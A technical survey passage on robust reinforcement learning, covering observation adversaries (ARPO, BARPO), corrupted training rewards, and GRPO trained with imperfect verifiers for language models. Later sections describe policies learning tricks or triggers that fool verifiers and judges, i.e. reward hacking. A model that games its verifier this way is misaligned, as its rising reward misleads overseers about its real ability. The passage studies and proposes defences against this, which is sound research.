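Here $\Delta$ is the initial shortfall in worst-case return, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, $L$ limits how fast the true gradient changes, and $L_{\theta\vartheta}$ limits how fast the policy's gradient changes with the observation. $\mu$ measures how strongly the adversary's objective curves upward. The inaccuracy $\delta$ is the most the adversary could still gain, to first order, by choosing another permitted observation.

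The first term shrinks as $K^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The second shrinks during training only if the adversary becomes more accurate. SPO approaches a stationary point of the natural return at the same $K^{-1/2}$ rate. Neither result implies that the policy is good. Gradient domination would imply that a nearly stationary policy is nearly optimal, but it can fail under an observation adversary.

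### Whether a neural policy meets the assumptions

The theorem needs five properties. They depend on whether the policy is a softmax over a few actions or a Gaussian over continuous ones.

| Assumption | Softmax policy | Gaussian policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients change smoothly | Yes, with smooth activations and bounded weights | No: the rate of change grows with the action's distance from the mean |
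| Sampled gradients are bounded | Yes, with bounded weights and returns | No, for the same reason |
| Visitation changes smoothly | Yes, with bounded weights | Yes, if the standard deviation also stays above a minimum |
| Variance is bounded | Yes, with bounded weights and returns | Yes, if the standard deviation also stays above a minimum |
| The adversary's objective is strongly convex | No, if all returns are positive | No, with more observed numbers than actions |

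The visitation assumption holds even without the smoothness of physical environments, which Li and colleagues use to justify it. In any environment, the distribution over states and actions changes by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities.

Strong convexity carries the proof, and it is the least realistic of the five. The assumption applies to the sampled objective

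$$\hat v(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\hat Q(s,a)\,\log\pi(a|s+\vartheta_s),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the observed return. For every state and action, this function of the error must curve upward in every direction. If all returns are positive, no policy satisfies the condition. Each $\log\pi(a|o)$ would have to curve upward as the observation $o$ varies, so each probability $\pi(a|o)$ would too, and so would their sum over actions. But that sum is always 1.

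The assumption fails for robots even when returns are negative. PPO usually uses a Gaussian policy whose spread does not depend on the observation. If the action is exactly the policy's mean, its log-probability is at its maximum, so the objective curves downward or is flat when the return is positive. When the return is negative, the objective curves upward, but only in observation directions that change the mean action. Hopper has 11 observed numbers and 3 motor torques, so at least 8 directions are flat.

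The proof also treats the strongest adversary as minimising $\hat v(s,a)$ for every action at once. A real observation adversary picks one observation before the agent draws its action. If there are two actions and both have positive value, making one less likely makes the other more likely, so no single observation can minimise $\hat v(s,a)$ for both.

Without convexity, a small $\delta$ does not show that the adversary is strong. For example, $\delta$ is zero at an observation where the return is at a local maximum, because the gradient is zero there, even though every nearby observation would do more harm. The algorithm also stops after a fixed number of steps, even if it has not reached the target $\delta$.

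If the assumption held, the strongest adversary would change smoothly with the policy, by at most $L_{\vartheta\theta}/\mu$ per unit of parameter change, where $L_{\vartheta\theta}$ bounds how fast the adversary's gradient changes with the policy. That would remove the kinks that appear when the adversary switches abruptly between observations. A large enough penalty on the size of the error would create the missing curvature, as in the work on distributionally robust training that Li and colleagues cite, but the penalized adversary would no longer be the strongest one.

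The version of ARPO built on PPO differs further from the theorem, in which new episodes are sampled under attack at each step of the adversary. The PPO code collects clean episodes and introduces false observations only in the loss. For each recorded action, it searches for the observation that minimises the clipped PPO objective, which makes the action less likely if its estimated advantage is positive and more likely if it is negative. The attack therefore depends on the action the agent drew, but it doesn't account for where the altered behaviour would lead, because the later states and rewards come from the clean episode.

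### A trap in a two-state process

Li and colleagues attribute ARPO's low natural returns to the shape of its objective. The strongest adversary lowers the return of fragile policies but not of robust ones, which creates regions of low return between robust policies that gradient ascent cannot cross. They demonstrate this in a process with two states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, in which the adversary may swap the observations.

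In state 2, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step whatever it does. In state 1, the reward is -0.45 for action 1 and -0.1 for action 2, but action 1 moves the agent to state 2 with probability 0.3, compared with 0.01 for action 2. Once in state 2, the agent stays there with probability 0.8 if it takes action 1 and 0.01 if it takes action 2. The best policy always takes action 1, so swapping its observations doesn't affect it.

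Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that the agent takes action 1 when it is truly in state 1 and state 2. If both states are equally likely at the start, solving the Bellman equations gives the return

$$F(x,y)=-1-3.5x+\frac{(0.59+2.61x)(0.6+0.35x)}{1-0.711y+0.261x}.$$

Raising $y$ always helps, but raising $x$ helps only if $y$ is above about 0.78, because giving up reward to reach state 2 is worthwhile only if the agent then tends to stay there.

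As before, $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the agent takes action 1 when it sees state 1 and state 2, respectively. Without an adversary, the return is $F(p,q)$. If the smaller of $p$ and $q$ is below 0.78, the strongest adversary makes the agent use the larger probability in state 1 and the smaller in state 2.

| Policy | $p$ | $q$ | Natural return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
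| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Action 1 only on seeing state 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | $-2.09$ |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 0 | $-0.65$ | $-0.65$ |
| Action 1 only on seeing state 1 | 1 | 0 | $-2.09$ | $-2.09$ |

Starting from "always action 2", SPO raises $q$. At $q=0.1$ the natural return improves from $-0.65$ to $-0.62$, but the worst-case return falls to $-0.82$. Every other small change also lowers the worst-case return, so ARPO stays at "always action 2". Raising $p$ and $q$ together avoids any loss from swaps, but the return falls to $-0.94$ when both are about 0.34 and recovers to $-0.65$ only when both reach 0.63.

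According to Li and colleagues, about a third of starting policies end at this poor policy. The share depends on how the algorithm represents and updates the policy. A direct calculation gives about a quarter, using very small gradient steps on $p$ and $q$ and starting pairs spread evenly over all possible values. In the same calculation, SPO reaches "always action 1" from every start.

### The disconnected set of robust policies

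Li and colleagues relate the trap to the set of policies whose return no swap can reduce. This set contains every policy with $p=q$ and every policy with $q$ below both $p$ and 0.78. Its larger part connects to the optimum only along the line $p=q$ above 0.78, so removing the single policy $p=q=0.78$ disconnects the set.

Robustness in this sense is a weak property, because the set includes even the policy with the lowest return in the whole process, which no swap can make worse. The narrow link is not what stops ARPO. The lowest point of the valley on the line is at 0.34, well inside the larger part, and a policy that starts at $p=q=0.5$ climbs easily through the link to the optimum.

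The valley would also exist without the adversary, because an agent that could not see its state would have $p=q$ and face the same valley in its natural return. SPO avoids the valley by temporarily treating the two observations differently. The adversary penalizes that difference, which pushes the policy back to the line $p=q$.

### How much the example explains about networks

The two-state process proves that a trap can exist even if one policy is best for both objectives, but it does not show how common traps are in a network with thousands of parameters, where there may be many more ways around a valley. It also reproduces only half of the pattern Li and colleagues describe. On simulated robots, SPO finds policies that have high natural return but that an attacker can ruin, whereas in the two-state process SPO always finds the optimal robust policy.

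The robot experiments give better evidence. On all four robots that Li and colleagues tested, training with their weaker adversary gave both a higher natural return and a higher measured worst-case return than ARPO. Judging by the attacks used to measure worst-case return, ARPO did not reach the best value of its own objective, and the need for robustness does not fully explain its low natural return.

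ARPO may usually fail because the landscape is full of traps, because it learns too slowly for the training budget, or because its loss, which uses clean episodes and an adversary that knows the action, poorly reflects worst-case return. One could test these explanations by starting ARPO from a policy that already does well on both measures. If the policy continued to do well, traps or slow learning would be the likely cause, whereas if it deteriorated, the cause would be the loss.

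Li and colleagues also analyse the curvature of the objective near stationary policies, and infer that greater robustness may help a policy generalise. Their theorem for ARPO assumes a step size of at least 2 divided by the smallest curvature at the peak. A step that large overshoots the peak in every direction and lands at least as far from it as it started. Gradient ascent settles at a peak only with steps smaller than 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the theorem cannot explain which policies training settles on.

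### An adversary that maximises the change in behaviour

Their remedy, bilevel ARPO (BARPO), keeps the outer problem but changes what the adversary wants. Instead of minimising return, it picks the observation that changes the policy's behaviour most:

$$\nu^\diamond(s)=\arg\max_{o\in B(s)}\ \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o)\big).$$

The divergence is easy to compute because it needs only the policy network, not a value estimate. For a small observation error $\vartheta$, it is approximately $\tfrac12\vartheta^{\top}F_s\vartheta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F_s$ measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the observation. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, an error that shifts the mean action by 0.05 gives a divergence of 0.125.

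The divergence is zero at the true observation and positive around it, so its gradient there is zero and plain gradient ascent starting there would never move. BARPO uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step and so moves the search away from that point.

To justify the substitute, Li and colleagues prove a bound for an adversary that takes $k$ gradient steps to reduce the value. If its steps are no larger than $1/(\lambda+c)$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the value with respect to the observation and $c$ is a positive margin, then

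$$V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\ \ge\ \frac{2c}{k\,\lambda_{\max}(F_s)}\,\text{KL}+O(\text{KL}^{3/2}),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(F_s)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F_s$. The argument is that each step lowers the value by at least $c$ times its squared length, and an adversary that has changed the behaviour a lot must have travelled some distance. The appendix prints one inequality in this argument the wrong way round, but the next step uses the correct version.

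The bound concerns a different adversary from BARPO's. It implies that an adversary which reduces value and changes behaviour must have done some harm, but not that the observation with the largest divergence is harmful. Suppose the policy takes the better of two actions with probability 0.6 at the true state, and the adversary can show observations that change this probability to 0.99 or 0.2. The divergences are 1.18 and 0.38 respectively, so BARPO's adversary chooses the first observation, which helps the agent.

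The bound is also weak where it applies. With $\lambda=10$, a step size of 0.05, ten steps and $\lambda_{\max}(F_s)=100$, it guarantees a loss of only 0.002 for a divergence of 0.1, before the error term. That term is negligible only for small divergences, but BARPO's adversary searches for large ones. The code uses a fixed step size without checking the curvature condition.

An upper bound on the harm would be more useful for a defence. Zhang and colleagues' total variation bound gives one in terms of KL divergence, because total variation is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. If the largest divergence is small, no permitted observation can do much damage. However, at $\gamma=0.99$ with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only for divergences below about 0.00005. The bound would also support penalising the divergence directly, whereas BARPO maximises return at the observation where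 the divergence is largest.

The substitute works better late in training than early. When there are two actions and the policy almost always takes the right one, the divergence is generally largest where the right action is least likely, which is also where the immediate harm is greatest. Early in training, the policy is often wrong, so the adversary's choice may help or hurt it. This could be why BARPO is easier to train.

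### What BARPO does to the trap

In the two-state process, BARPO's adversary swaps the observations whenever $p$ and $q$ differ. The objective becomes $F(q,p)$, which is SPO's objective with the two probabilities exchanged, so it has no trap. From any start with $p\neq q$, gradient ascent first raises $p$ and later $q$, and reaches "always action 1". On the way, the natural return can get much worse. If the policy starts close to "always action 2", the return may fall below $-1.8$ before it recovers.

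Li and colleagues claim that weakening the adversary preserves the optimal robust policy. This is true in that the Bellman optimal policy still maximises the objective in the restricted problem, since no permitted observation affects it. But fragile policies can do just as well. For example, in a one-decision problem where the agent always starts in state 1 and action 1 always earns 1, a policy might take action 1 with probability 0.01 on seeing state 1 and 0.99 on seeing state 2. This policy scores 0.99 against BARPO's adversary, which shows it state 2, but its natural return is 0.01.

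The practical algorithm excludes such policies by adding the ordinary PPO objective for clean observations, with a weight $\kappa$ on the attacked part. In the two-state process, however, this makes "always action 2" a local maximum again if $\kappa$ is above about 0.14, and Li and colleagues chose $\kappa$ from 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Adding the same clean objective to ARPO gives the same threshold, so the weaker adversary no longer has an advantage at this local maximum.

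BARPO also lacks a convergence theorem like ARPO's. Both algorithms hold the adversary's choice fixed when they compute the policy's gradient. This is valid in ARPO if the strongest adversary is unique, because a small change in a choice that already minimises return has no first-order effect. BARPO's adversary does not minimise return, so changes in its choice can have a first-order effect, and the update is generally not the gradient of the stated objective.

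### Giving up the strongest adversary

Other methods change the policy's objective as well as its training. For example, Xiangyu Liu and others proposed a method in 2024 that prepares a set of non-dominated policies and adapts the choice among them during deployment. A policy is non-dominated if no other policy does at least as well against every attacker and better against some. In the one-decision example with two swappable states, matching the action to the observation earns 1 without an attack and 0 if the attacker always swaps. Choosing the opposite action reverses these rewards. An agent that keeps both policies can learn over many episodes which one earns more.

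Standard algorithms for repeated choice can guarantee an average return close to that of the best single policy in the set, with a shortfall that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes. Because this guarantee applies over many episodes, it doesn't protect the first one, and an attacker that knows which policy the agent is about to use can defeat either of these two policies.

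*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire et al., 2025) treats the true state as hidden and uses the agent's beliefs about it to balance value against robustness. In the same example, an agent that sees state 1 and believes with probability 0.8 that the observation is true expects 0.8 from action 1, compared with 0.5 from a coin flip. But if the attacker swaps more often than the agent believes, action 1 may earn less than the coin flip, which guarantees 0.5 whatever the attacker does.

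Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the damage an attack may do instead of only its size. Their example is an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. Corrupted observations do little harm on open ground, but on the bridge they can make the task impossible. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

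$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^*(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

The three terms are the values that a policy adapted to each case can achieve under $\xi$, under the worst attack, and with no attack. If the value is 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst one, an attack with $\alpha=0.6$ must still allow an adapted policy to achieve at least 6.8.

The choice of $\alpha$ also determines when a safer action is preferable. Roughly, its gain under the worst attack must exceed $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its loss without an attack. At $\alpha=0.6$, a detour that loses 2 without an attack must gain more than 3 under the worst attack. A policy trained this way may therefore take risks that are suboptimal under the max–min objective.

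Schott and colleagues claim that if the worst attack reduces every action's value to the same constant, reward-preserving attacks leave the ranking of actions unchanged. For observation attacks, this condition holds only in trivial problems where all policies earn the same return. Once the agent has chosen an action, a false observation does not alter the reward or the next state. So if every action in every state had the same value $v$ under the worst attack, every action's expected immediate reward would be $(1-\gamma)v$.

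The definition also excludes no attacks in the restricted problem of Li and colleagues. In that problem, the Bellman optimal policy keeps its full value under every permitted attack, so an adapted policy can always achieve that value. Every permitted attack is therefore reward-preserving for any $\alpha$, including the attack that creates the trap in the two-state process.

The practical method uses a slowly updated copy of the current policy in place of the best adapted policy, which nobody knows. It trains a critic to predict the return after an attack of a given size. From 40 candidate sizes, it takes the largest that meets the target as the limit, then draws the actual size from an exponential distribution with 99% of its probability below that limit. The average attack is therefore only about 22% of the limit. Schott and colleagues do not claim global convergence even for their tabular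 algorithm, which converges to a locally stable solution.

They tested the method with soft actor-critic on one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Policies trained with $\alpha=0.6$ withstood a wider range of attack sizes than policies trained with a fixed or uniformly random size. The tests used random noise and two kinds of single gradient step as attacks, but no attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Such an attacker did by far the most damage to the Hopper policy described earlier, so these results may overstate robustness.

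The case for weaker adversaries is strongest when they serve only as a training aid. Li and colleagues, for example, gradually increase the permitted error from zero over the first three quarters of training, which leaves the target unchanged. Strong attacks are also comparatively rare in deployment, as they point out, so sacrificing a lot of natural return to resist them may not be worthwhile. But in continuous control, where small errors usually change the best action, a weaker adversary can change which policy is best. In that case, a high return against the weaker adversary is not evidence that the policy will do well against the strongest one.

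## Corrupted rewards and training data: from natural policy gradient to GRPO

An adversary that corrupts the training data harms the agent by teaching it the wrong policy, which lowers its natural return. The adversary does not need to be present when the trained agent acts. Policy gradient methods have guarantees against such an adversary even when they learn from samples. The same problem arises in training language models, whose rewards often come from imperfect automatic checkers.

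### A corrupted share of the episodes

The adversary in the 2021 data-corruption paper by Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied observation adversaries) may change rewards and transitions in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training episodes. It knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and it sees the reward and transition that follow each action before deciding whether to replace them.

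For every algorithm facing this adversary, there is a decision process in which the algorithm has at least a ¼ probability of failing to get within $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$ of the optimum. With 1% corruption and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. To see why, suppose one slot machine pays out on 50% of plays and a second on either 50.5% or 49.5%. By changing the outcome of 1% of plays, the adversary can make a 50.5% machine look like a 49.5% one, so the learner cannot find out which machine is better, however long it plays.

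### Why bounded corruption does limited harm

Zhang and colleagues analyse the natural policy gradient (NPG), a close relative of TRPO that turns each update into a regression. The learner estimates Q-values from a batch of episodes and fits them with a linear function $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ of known features $\phi$. It then sets

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a|s)\,e^{\eta\,w\cdot\phi(s,a)}.$$

If corrupted rewards must lie between 0 and 1, like the true average rewards, a few bad episodes cannot move the fit far. For example, if returns range from 0 to 10, corrupting 1% of them changes their average by at most 0.1. With enough data, the squared error of the fit is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the shortfall in return grows with the square root of that error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

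$$W\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $W$ limits the length of $w$. The learner does not need to know $\varepsilon$. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those that training produced.

The regression step relies on every policy's Q-function being linear in $\phi$. A table with one feature per state-action pair always satisfies this. With a few fixed features, or a neural network, the fit may be wrong even on clean data, and more data would not correct it.

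The constant $\kappa$ measures coverage by comparing the states that the optimal policy visits with those where training episodes start. If the optimal policy spends 20% of its time in a state where only 0.1% of episodes start, $\kappa$ is at least 200 in the tabular case, which makes the bound at least 14 times larger than with perfect coverage. Poor coverage matters because the adversary can choose which episodes to corrupt. If only 1% of episodes reach a state, corrupting those episodes is enough to falsify everything the learner observes there.

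In the tabular setting, a sharper version of the bound is $\sqrt{|A|\kappa\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^5}$. With two actions, perfect coverage, $\gamma=0.9$ and 1% corruption, this is about 45, although the return cannot exceed 10. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one episode in 2,000. The lower bound for the same problem is 0.05, so the true loss from corruption could be anywhere from 0.05 to 10.

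### Filtering out unbounded corruption

If corrupted rewards can be arbitrarily large, a single one can ruin the regression. Filtered policy gradient (FPG) therefore replaces ordinary regression with SEVER, a method from robust statistics. SEVER fits the data, computes the gradient of each sample's loss, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. If they vary too much, it removes the samples with the largest gradients in that direction, using a random cut-off, and fits again.

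The squared error of this fit grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the shortfall in return grows as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Halving the shortfall requires reducing corruption by a factor of 16, compared with a factor of four for NPG when rewards are bounded. The proof also requires the clean rewards to have limited variance and the corrupted share of each batch to stay below a fixed constant.

Another version removes the coverage assumption by giving the agent a bonus reward for exploring. Its bound grows as $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$ for $d$ features, and this expression equals about 52 with ten features and 1% corruption. Zhang and colleagues remark that the bound becomes vacuous at about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ features, or 22 at 1% corruption, but their formula implies a much lower limit.

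To test FPG with neural networks, they added the filter to TRPO and trained policies on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs per setting. The attack reversed the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by a factor $\delta$. For each algorithm, they tried seven values of $\delta$ from 1 to 64 and reported the most damaging one. TRPO failed completely on every task, while FPG did about as well as TRPO does without an attack. The most damaging value for TRPO was always $\delta=64$. On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO still learned well when $\delta$ was 4 or less, which fits the theorem for bounded corruption.

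At $\delta=100$, TRPO learned to make a simulated cheetah run backwards. If the corrupted episodes otherwise resemble the rest, the average reward is $0.99-1.00=-0.01$ times the true one, so running backwards earns a higher average reward than running forwards. At $\delta=64$, the average is still 0.35 times the true reward, so TRPO probably failed there because the rewards varied so much.

The proof does not cover these runs, because the Q-functions are not linear, the actions are continuous and the starting states do not give good coverage. The attack was also much weaker than the theory allows, because it changed no transitions and its large rewards made the corrupted episodes easier to filter out. An adversary that stayed just below the filter's threshold might do more harm. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether PPO can be protected in the same way. PPO's clipping limits the probability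 ratio but not the advantage, so it is not a substitute for the filter.

### GRPO and the unreliable verifier

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, does limit the advantage. It samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and scores them with a verifier, such as a program that runs unit tests on generated code. Response $i$ gets the advantage

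$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\hat\sigma$ measures how widely the group's rewards spread around it (their standard deviation). GRPO puts this advantage into a clipped objective like PPO's, without a critic. If 2 of 8 responses pass and a pass earns 1, the passes get an advantage of 1.73 and the failures get $-0.58$. If all eight pass or all fail, the group contributes no gradient.

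No advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 2.6 when $G=8$, however large a corrupted reward is. But one enormous reward in a group of eight would give the other seven responses almost identical advantages, which would barely distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. This cannot happen when every reward is 0 or 1, and the effect of corruption then depends on which rewards are wrong.

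Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a verifier that makes random errors. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the probability that it accepts a correct response, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. Their difference is $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. On average, a correct response gets an advantage $J/\sigma$ higher than an incorrect one, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The probability $p$ of an incorrect response then changes at the rate

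$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

$p$ falls to zero if $J$ is positive and rises to one if $J$ is negative. If $J$ is zero, the average update is zero.

Suppose half the responses are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones. Then $J=0.6$, $\sigma=0.49$ and the advantage gap is 1.22. With a perfect verifier the gap would be 2, so learning starts 39% slower but reaches the same final accuracy. If the verifier instead accepts 95% of incorrect responses, $J=-0.05$ and accuracy falls towards zero.

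When $J$ is positive, noise can slow the last stage of learning by much more than a constant factor, although Rad and colleagues summarise this case as "rate, not fate". The remaining error eventually falls as $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a correct response, but only as $1/t$ if it sometimes does. With the slower rate, $t$ must grow tenfold, rather than about threefold, to reduce the error to a tenth.

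The equation is a mean-field description, which replaces random updates with their average and small steps with continuous time. It also follows a single prompt in isolation, omits clipping and the KL penalty, and assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct. A model that never answers a prompt correctly has no correct responses to reinforce, so it cannot start learning.

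Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy on separate problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But training budgets are limited, so slower learning can also mean a worse result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the scores at $J=0.3$ as 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

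### Two experiments with opposite titles

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems and measured the average share of unit tests passed on 90 others, with a penalty for badly formatted answers. In their main experiment, each time a prompt came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every test result for the whole group of responses. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained on mathematics problems and replaced some reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced.

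| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Error | Random reversal of a group's test results | Fixed wrong reference answer |
| Result at 10% noise | 0.884, against 0.890 with clean rewards | 1.5 points below clean training |
| Higher noise rates | 1.4 points below clean at 25%, 2.0 at 30%, much worse from 40% | Losses grow steadily, to 9.8 points at 100% |

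The results are fairly close at 10% noise. Plesner and colleagues' results are also uncertain. At 20% noise, their 95% interval runs from 2.9 points below clean training to 1.8 points above it, so they do not claim a general tolerance threshold.

Reversing a whole group is also a mild kind of error. It flips the sign of every advantage, so if each group is reversed with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one. At 20% noise, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size.

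Independent errors do more damage than whole-group reversals. If 90% of responses in a large group are correct and the noise rate is 10%, the clean advantage gap is 3.33. Whole-group reversals reduce it to 2.67 on average, but independent errors reduce it to 2.08 because they also increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The experiments of Plesner and colleagues are consistent with this. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group reversals, 0.864 when they reversed each response's results independently, and 0.854 when they reversed individual tests, though the last two figures come from only two runs each. $J$ is 0.8 in all three cases, so it does not fully determine the result.

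Zhu and Kang started from an earlier finding by Rulin Shao and others, who had trained a model on labels that were supposedly all wrong and still came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500, a standard test. At least 16% of those labels were actually correct, because some problems had several valid answers and the checker sometimes failed to recognise the same answer in another form. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct labels, training on the rest gave accuracy 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points below it on AIME and AMC, two sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answer properly.

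They also tried five modified versions of GRPO with half the labels wrong. All five produced models that scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than those trained on clean data, including one version that was designed for noisy rewards and given the true noise rates. Naturally occurring errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 62% of a sample of 600 database-query problems, and models trained on the original versions were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

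Gupta and Joshi attribute the different conclusions to the type of noise, which was random reversals in one case and wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes in the other. Applying the theory of Rad and colleagues to each prompt separately helps explain why this matters. With 20% random reversals, $J$ is 0.6 for every prompt, because each reward has an 80% chance of being right whenever the prompt appears. A wrong reference answer stays wrong, so the verifier rejects every correct response to that prompt and accepts incorrect ones that match the label. $J$ is then negative for that prompt, even if the average over all prompts is positive.

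Taken literally, the equation predicts that accuracy falls to zero on every mislabelled prompt where the model sometimes gives the incorrect labelled answer. Zhu and Kang measured accuracy on other problems, where it did not collapse this way. Because the theory treats each prompt in isolation, it cannot predict how learning on one prompt affects the answers to another.

### Errors that someone chooses, or that the policy finds

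An adversary can do far more harm than random errors at the same rate. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts. If 5% of verdicts are wrong at random, $J$ is 0.9 and the model still learns. An adversary who can change 5% of verdicts can reject every correct response, which reduces $J$ to zero or below. Rad and colleagues predict that random errors eventually do no harm as long as $J$ is positive, while the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues shows that corruption chosen by an adversary can cause a loss that no amount of data removes.

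Even without an adversary, the policy may learn to produce responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, 49% are ordinary mistakes and 1% use a trick that always fools the verifier. The verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of ordinary mistakes. Its overall false-positive rate is 11.8%, so $J$ is 0.78, which looks safe. But the trick earns the most reward. As training removes the ordinary mistakes, the trick makes up a growing share of the remaining errors, and $J$ falls towards $-0.1$.

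Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found this kind of failure in controlled arithmetic tasks. A verifier that consistently rejected certain correct answers had much the same effect as random noise, but one that consistently accepted certain wrong answers could halt progress or destroy performance. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the verifier wrongly accepted responses with a "python" trigger, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this collapse, because the policy gained too little from it.

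Faulty verifiers do not always cause this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines the errors already present in a set of unit tests instead of adding artificial ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected accuracy on other problems. The result may differ when a language model is the judge. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. They ran the experiment only once with each judge and did not establish that the policy had exploited the weaker one.

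*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of a reward error depends heavily on the initial policy. The paper studies exact gradients, a single prompt and softmax policies whose logits are linear in fixed features. Mistakenly rewarding a very unlikely response has little effect at first, but the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. With features of length 1 and a reward error of 1, the bound keeps the policy within a total variation distance of 0.01 for one unit of training time if the response's starting probability is below about one in a million. For the same guarantee over two units, the starting probability must be about 22,000 times lower. Some errors can help, because giving a mediocre response too low a reward can stop the policy from settling on it before finding a better one.

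We cannot tell from rising reward which of these things is happening. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the data available during training are generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted responses. The same prompts, responses and verdicts can be consistent with different sets of correct responses, much as the two slot machines looked the same to the learner. They propose auditing some responses independently and using the results to correct the update.

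### Certifying the sign of an advantage

For tasks with no automatic check, developers often use a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much this model can change before a response's advantage changes sign. The sign determines whether the response's own term in the update makes that response more or less likely. Certificates against altered observations instead concern how a trained policy acts.

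The reward in their analysis is $r=w\cdot h+b$, where the features $h$ of a response are fixed and only the weights $w$ of the final layer are uncertain. They use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Changing $w$ to $w'$ changes the advantage of response $j$ by $(w'-w)\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. The sign therefore stays the same for any change in $w$ shorter than

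$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.3, but the first is at a distance of 2 from the average features and the second is at a distance of 0.5. Their radii are 0.15 and 0.6, so the sign of the second response's advantage is four times as robust.

Ono and colleagues note that other policy gradient methods can use the same idea. In standard GRPO the radius is unchanged, because dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign. REINFORCE without a baseline uses the reward itself, so the radius becomes $|r_j|/\|h_j\|$ if $b$ is fixed. PPO subtracts a critic's prediction $V(x)$ for prompt $x$. For a single decision, the radius is then $|r_j-V(x)|/\|h_j\|$ if the critic is also fixed. Fixing the critic is a strong assumption, because the critic learned from the same reward model and would have changed with it. PPO's clipping can remove a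 response's gradient but cannot reverse it.

Their algorithm, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of change to guard against. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the two responses above get weights of $-0.33$ and $0.67$. The negative weight reverses the update for the less certain response rather than just ignoring that response.

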